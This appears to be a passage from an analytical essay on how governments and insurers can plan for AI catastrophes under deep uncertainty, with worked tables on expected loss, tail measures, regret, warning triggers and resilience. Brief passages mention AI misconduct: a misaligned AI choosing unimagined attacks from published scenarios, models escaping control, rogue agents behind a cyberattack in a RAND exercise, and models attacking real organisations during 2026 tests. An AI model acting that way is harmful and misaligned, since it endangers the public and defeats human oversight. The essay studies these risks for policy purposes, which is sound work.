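Insurers have practice estimating the losses from a catastrophe, but not its probability. The exercise about a car bomb in Atlanta, for example, covered only what the attack would cost. The paper's mathematics can't supply the probability either. It shows that an analyst who skips the exercise will estimate a lower expected loss than one who does it, but it measures this "bias" against the exercise's own result. It also assumes that underwriters' errors about losses cancel out on average, which nobody can check for events that have never occurred.

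Adding up the probabilities of scenarios also requires that the scenarios don't overlap. Ten scenarios in which terrorists use AI to make a virus may all describe the same danger, which would then be counted ten times. A scenario detailed enough to specify a street corner has almost no chance of happening exactly as written, so the underwriters have to price the whole class of events it represents and decide where that class ends.

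*Dark Speculation* acknowledges other problems. A badly aligned AI might use published scenarios to work out which attacks nobody has imagined, and deliberately choose one of those. People could also get ideas for attacks from the scenarios. Analysts who have assessed many possible disasters may become too confident that they have missed few others.

### Should governments use such numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They reason that a government must justify to people any restrictions it places on them, and that a probability can serve as a justification only if it has a sound basis. They consider three possible bases: past cases, theory and personal judgment. No past events are similar enough to use for an estimate. Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk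 from asteroids, which they can count and whose orbits they can calculate, but there is no tested theory of how AI would destroy humanity. Personal judgment deserves trust if the forecaster has a good record.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can have such a record for rare events. Forecasters are usually scored on the squared difference between their forecast and the outcome. Someone who says 1% when the true chance is 1 in 1,000 loses 0.00008 points on average compared with giving the true chance. Someone who says 60% when the true chance is 50% loses 0.01, about 120 times as much. A forecaster could therefore overstate every rare danger tenfold and still rank near the top. It would take about 300 independent questions on which the event never happened to show with 95% confidence that the forecaster's 1% is too high, and the tournament has resolved 38 questions on all subjects.

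They also point to how widely the estimates vary. In the tournament, an AI expert at the 75th percentile and a superforecaster at the 25th gave probabilities of extinction that differed by a factor of at least 100, after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

Much of this is right, but it counts equally against low estimates. The record can't confirm a probability of 3% or one of 1 in 100,000, and a government still has to decide what to do. If it could halve the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe for $1 billion and declined because that costs too much, it would be acting as if the chance were below 1 in 5,000, even if it never stated a number. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the government might have other reasons, such as doubting that the measure would work. Stating its estimate would at least show which reason it had.

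A wide range of estimates can also be enough to choose between policies. The table compares invented policies using the tournament's two median probabilities of an AI catastrophe, 2.13% and 12%, and values the loss at $100 trillion.

| Policy | Cost | Cut in the risk | Worth at 2.13% | Worth at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 billion | 1% of it | $21 billion | $120 billion |
| B | $1 trillion | 25% of it | $533 billion | $3 trillion |
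| C | $50 billion | 0.1% of it | $2 billion | $12 billion |

Policy A is worth its cost under both estimates and policy C under neither, so the two groups' dispute affects only the decision about policy B. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, so they might well accept A. Someone who put the chance at 1 in 100,000 would reject A, because it would then be worth only $10 million.

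Even that sceptic would agree that A gives the most protection per dollar, then B, then C. The probability of catastrophe multiplies the value of all three equally, so it affects how much to spend but not which to fund first. The biosecurity panel's answers can help in the same way. Its specialists thought that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring the yearly risk back down from 1.5% to 0.4%. If both numbers are ten times too high, those measures still remove nearly three-quarters of the risk. However, the ranking depends on estimates of how well each policy works, and forecasters have no record on that question either for catastrophes that have never happened.

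## Which planning methods keep rare disasters in view, and what do they cost?

Ranking policies by protection per dollar doesn't determine how much protection to buy. That depends on how a planner weighs a rare disaster against everyday costs. Suppose a government sees three possible futures for AI and is choosing between two plans. Plan A prepares only for the central future. Plan B also pays for monitoring, backup systems and emergency staff. The table gives invented losses in billions of dollars.

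| Future | Probability | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 70% | 0 | 10 |
| Bad | 27% | 20 | 15 |
| Catastrophic | 3% | 1,000 | 300 |

A planner who looks only at the most likely future chooses A, and 70% of the time nothing happens to make anyone regret it.

### Averages and the worst 5%

The expected, or average, loss is about 35 for A and 20 for B, so B is better on this measure. Nearly all of its advantage comes from the catastrophic future. If the bad future keeps its 27% chance and the chance of catastrophe falls below about 0.8%, A has the lower expected loss. The government therefore needs to know only whether the true chance of catastrophe is above or below about 0.8%, not whether it is exactly 3%.

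Expected shortfall over the worst 5% averages the 3% of cases that are catastrophic with another 2% that are merely bad. It is (3 × 1,000 + 2 × 20)/5 = 608 for A and 186 for B. This measure can obscure how much a protective plan loses in the central future. If B lost 100 there instead of 10, its expected shortfall would rise only to 220, although its expected loss would be about 83, more than twice A's. Expected shortfall therefore works better as a limit on risk than as the only basis for choosing a plan.

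Financial regulators use limits of this kind. Under *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, from the European insurance regulator EIOPA, an insurer must hold enough capital to cover its losses in all but the worst one year in 200. An insurer would need capital of 1,000 if it faced plan A's losses and 300 if it faced plan B's.

The insurance rule sets capital by a single percentile of losses, known as value-at-risk, so the size of losses beyond that percentile has no effect. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.4% a year, the required capital would fall to 20 for A and 15 for B, while expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 0.5% of cases, would still be 804 for A and 243 for B. The required capital would stay the same even if the catastrophe cost a thousand times as much. The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for banks, replaced value-at-risk with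 expected shortfall in its rules on market losses to capture tail risk.

A one-in-200 standard would be weak protection against an AI catastrophe. Over a century, an insurer that only just meets it has a 39% chance of at least one year with larger losses than the standard covers. Unlike an insurer, a civilization has no peers that can take over if it fails. The European rule also covers only risks that insurers can quantify. Stelling and colleagues found that most AI companies have no equivalent limit that outsiders can check.

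### When a tiny chance decides everything

Pascal's mugging is a philosophical thought experiment about what can go wrong with expected values. An unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fortune. The passer-by thinks the chance of this is one in a quadrillion. The stranger keeps raising the promised sum until the expected gain is worth more than the wallet.

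Advocates of disaster planning can do the same with losses. If the chance of catastrophe in the example were one in a million, B would still have the lower expected loss as long as it prevented about $6 quadrillion of damage. Anyone who counts all the people who might ever live can easily reach a number that large. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor note in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that cost-benefit analysis with infinite values tends to produce absurd conclusions.

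The case for plan B rests on a 3% chance of a limited loss, so it doesn't need such numbers. Many published estimates for AI are also in whole percentages. They may be wrong, but doubting a 3% estimate is a different problem from deciding how to act on a reliable estimate of one in a quadrillion.

When a risk really is tiny, a planner can limit the size of the loss, as Weitzman did, or ignore probabilities below a cutoff, as Britain's risk assessment does. The cutoff has to apply to a whole class of danger, because otherwise a planner could split a 3% risk into a few thousand detailed scenarios, each with a chance below 1 in 100,000, and ignore them all. Planners should also become more sceptical as the claimed losses grow, as the underwriters in *Dark Speculation* do.

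### Rules that need no probabilities

A planner who distrusts all the probabilities can use minimax regret, which means choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest. A plan's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the best available plan in that future. Plan A has regrets of 0, 5 and 700 in the three futures, and plan B has regrets of 10, 0 and 0, so the planner chooses B.

The result would be the same if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, because the rule never uses that probability. Adding another option can also change the choice. Suppose plan C halts the country's AI programme, losing 200 in the central and bad futures and nothing in the catastrophic one.

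| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in the most likely future | 0 | 10 | 200 | A |
| Expected loss | 35 | 20 | 194 | B |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | 608 | 186 | 200 | B |
| Largest possible loss | 1,000 | 300 | 200 | C |
| Largest regret | 1,000 | 300 | 200 | C |

Both rules that ignore probability now favour C, although its expected loss is nearly ten times B's.

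In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected more broadly that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including precaution itself, because each carries some risk of serious harm. If a country halts its programme, for instance, a careless rival might take the lead and cause the catastrophe anyway. A rule against any plan that could end in catastrophe would then forbid A, B and C, leaving the government with no permitted option.

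Sunstein still supported a narrower principle for catastrophes, under which governments take precautions but also weigh what they lose by taking them. In the example, plan B gives up 10 in the central future to save 700 in the catastrophic one, which is worthwhile under a wide range of probabilities. Plan C gives up another 190 to save another 300, which lowers the expected loss only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 39%.

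### Testing plans against many futures

Robust decision making is a compromise between trusting a probability and ignoring it. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes using computers to make better decisions under deep uncertainty, "not to make better predictions". Analysts run each plan through many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and then try to improve it.

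In the example, they would vary how well plan B works as well as the chance of catastrophe:

| Plan B's loss in the catastrophic future | B has the lower expected loss if the chance of catastrophe is above |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0.8% |
| 700 | 1.9% |
| 900 | 5.4% |

If the backup systems barely work, even a 3% chance of catastrophe doesn't justify paying for them. A government arguing about whether the chance is 2% or 4% might learn more by testing the backup systems.

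Several writers want to use this method for AI. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a forum post, recommends generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that work well in almost all of them, instead of preparing extensively for the one to three most likely. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that companies and governments can disclose how they would respond to an emergency even if they never agree on how likely it is.

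The number of possible futures grows very quickly with the number of uncertain features. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that listed 14 uncertain features of AI's future, with 47 possible values between them, which combine into more than 15 million scenarios. The researchers used expert forecasts to reduce these to four, so those four are only as predictive as the forecasts.

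A computer could go through all 15 million, but somebody would first have to write a model that calculates how each plan performs in each scenario. Water planners can build such models because they understand how rivers and reservoirs behave, but nobody has a tested model of how an AI catastrophe would unfold. Analysts must also use judgment to choose the range of futures. If they test only chances of catastrophe below 0.5%, plan A will look robust, and if they test only chances above 2%, plan B will.

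### Waiting for a warning

A government could also begin with plan A and switch to plan B when a warning appears. Assume that monitoring adds 2 to the government's losses in every future, gives a timely warning in 80% of catastrophes, and raises a false alarm in 10% of other cases. After any alarm, the government's other losses are the same as under plan B. The table shows the expected losses, with the chance of the bad future fixed at 27%.

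| Chance of catastrophe | Plan A | Plan B | Switch after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.4 | 14.3 | 12.4 |
| 3% | 35.4 | 20.1 | 21.2 |

Waiting for a warning is the best choice at 1%, because the government rarely has to pay for full protection. At 3% it is slightly worse than paying from the start, and to match plan B the monitoring would have to catch about 85% of catastrophes in time.

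AI companies have adopted triggers more widely than any other method, in their frontier safety frameworks. In the slowdown of Astra, a trigger worked as intended. Mengesha finds that the frameworks have clear internal triggers, but that each covers only one company and one category of danger. The frameworks have no explicit trigger for a cyberattack that goes on to disable safety controls in biological laboratories, or for a model that escapes and survives without improving itself.

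Mengesha proposes a public registry to fill these gaps. An authority would publish scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan with their triggers for action, the steps they would take and the resources they had set aside. The authority could then spot two organisations relying on the same emergency staff, or a step that every organisation had left to another. Companies might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

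Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation that suggest why published responses might help. When players didn't know where a catastrophic threshold lay, they stopped investing enough to avoid it, even if they wanted to cooperate, because they no longer expected others to contribute. A registry would let each organisation see what the others intended to do, though it wouldn't locate the threshold.

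The system would also have to deal with badly set alarms. Too many false alarms damage its credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up. Companies also have commercial reasons to resist precise public triggers, which reduce their freedom to decide later.

A warning helps only if someone can respond to it. In *Radical Optionality*, Bullock and Winter (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but build the ability to regulate it competently later. They assume that building this capacity will take years, so governments can't wait until AI is transforming society. This resembles Ord's hedging across early and late arrival dates. It keeps immediate costs low, but if AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, a government that has only just started hiring may receive the warning before it can act on it.

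### Planning for the failure itself

Some disasters arrive without a usable warning. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and a tsunami more than 14 metres high disabled most of the electrical power at the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Engineers design nuclear plants to withstand hazards up to a stated size, called the design basis, but this tsunami was larger than the plant's defences could handle.

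The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) describes the American response. A task force found no imminent danger from US plants but recommended explicit requirements for events beyond the design basis. In March 2012, the commission ordered every plant to develop the ability to cope indefinitely without its permanently installed AC power.

The current rule, *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), requires planners to assume that the plant has lost all of this power and its normal means of removing heat. They must explain how they would keep the fuel cool and bring in outside help. They don't have to estimate how likely the loss is or guess which natural disaster caused it. A separate part of the rule covers explosions and fires that destroy large areas of a plant.

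This approach avoids the mistake of British pandemic planners, who prepared in detail for one disease. But the American rule requires plants to protect their emergency equipment only against natural hazards as large as those in the design basis, so a much larger flood could destroy that equipment along with the systems it is supposed to replace.

The commission's staff had proposed requiring plants to protect against hazards as scientists now understand them, but the commissioners voted three to two to reject this and other parts of the draft. According to *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the majority objected that the staff had not properly considered the legal requirements for imposing new rules on existing plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019) argued that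 the decision left plants relying on obsolete estimates of floods and earthquakes.

The commission put the cost of the 2019 rule at $7.2 million, or about $110,000 per site. That figure understates what this kind of planning costs, because it excludes most of the work, which plants had already done or begun under the 2012 orders.

For AI, the same approach would begin by assuming that a model has escaped and asking what people could still do. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have rehearsed this in an exercise they ran four times (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Participants played senior US security officials during a huge cyberattack and learned, about a week into the scenario, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

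The participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Some of these responses were incompatible, so a government can't plan its whole response without knowing the cause. But the participants would have needed secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure whoever was responsible. They also wanted a plan to find compromised systems, track them and shut them down, and said the US had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out.

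By Girven's count, RAND's team has run 52 such exercises on nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports separately on ten of them, in which 119 participants dealt with an AI-generated virus that had escaped by accident. The exercises are good at revealing missing equipment and plans, but they can't show how likely such emergencies are.

### The victims of precaution

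Japan responded to Fukushima more drastically than the US and shut down all its reactors. Fossil fuels replaced them, electricity became more expensive, and people used less of it, even in very cold weather. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices killed more people than the accident did. Slowing AI could likewise delay medical treatments, and a list of AI disasters would not include the people who died waiting for them.

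This is a reason to include the victims in the calculation. Plan B has the lower expected loss until its loss in the central future reaches about 32, roughly three times the original figure. If delayed treatments push the loss beyond that, the government should choose A or find a hedge that loses less in the central future. The American response to Fukushima was a hedge of this kind because it added emergency equipment and kept the reactors running.

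A hedge can also make the disaster more likely. If a government fears that a rival will reach artificial general intelligence first, it may speed up its own programme as insurance. The rival sees this and speeds up too, leaving both less time for safety. In the example, if adopting plan B raised the chance of catastrophe from 3% to more than about 8%, the government would do better with plan A.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the race to AGI is driven by the belief that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the US to be able to survive a rival's breakthrough, drawing on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear standoff. A country that could survive a rival getting there first would have less reason to take risks to win.

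Their answer works best for purely defensive preparations, such as a backup power grid, which threatens nobody. But they also recommend developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, and the adversary may struggle to tell these from preparations for an attack.

### Resilience as an alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid most of these calculations. They regard AI as a "normal" technology, closer to electricity or the internet than to a new species, and expect organisations to adopt it slowly and keep control of it. They recommend resilience, which means acting now to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong later. Many of their proposals are "no regret" policies, which should help whether or not AI becomes superintelligent. These include early warning systems, whistleblower protection, compulsory accident reporting and more technical expertise in government.

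A fourth plan, Plan R, shows the appeal of this. Spending 3 on general resilience lowers the total loss to 10 in the bad future and 700 in the catastrophic one.

| Chance of catastrophe | Plan A | Plan B | Plan R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4 | 11.4 | 4.9 |
| 1% | 15.4 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| 3% | 35.4 | 20.1 | 25.8 |

Plan R beats plan A even if catastrophe is impossible, because it pays for itself in the bad future. People who disagree completely about superintelligence can therefore both prefer it to plan A. Those who put the chance of catastrophe above about 1.6% would prefer plan B, because its stronger protection is then worth the higher cost.

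The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy, but not their view of danger. He argues that AI develops risky abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary measures such as stopping companies from selling some models. In May 2026, they replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones. To delay it for longer, they argue, governments would need ever more control over what people can research and publish. And if governments relied mainly on restrictions, one breakthrough that made training cheaper could make those restrictions ineffective.

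Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with earlier software for finding security flaws. Those tools outperformed people for years and were free to everyone, including criminals, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. The early years of internet attacks were still painful, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

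A few months can still help if defenders use them to repair those systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could provide that time. In that case, restrictions and resilience complement each other. Resilience also depends on people being able to recover afterwards, so it offers much less protection against a permanent loss of human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider that outcome by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They argue that a system that dangerously misunderstood its instructions would fail in less important work long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. The incidents of 2026 weaken this argument, because models attacked real organisations during the tests that were supposed to reveal such failures. But people noticed, the damage was limited, and the companies changed their methods, which is roughly how a resilient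 system should respond.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals could be regretted later. They favour releasing powerful models openly so that defenders everywhere can use them, and acknowledge that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, so changing course would only affect later models.

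The problem with the no-regret policies is that governments don't adopt them. Restricting a few companies may take one executive order, whereas resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the US government is currently good at this. Mengesha adds that the benefits are spread across society, while the costs fall on whoever has to slow down or keep emergency staff on standby. Each organisation therefore has a reason to let others pay.
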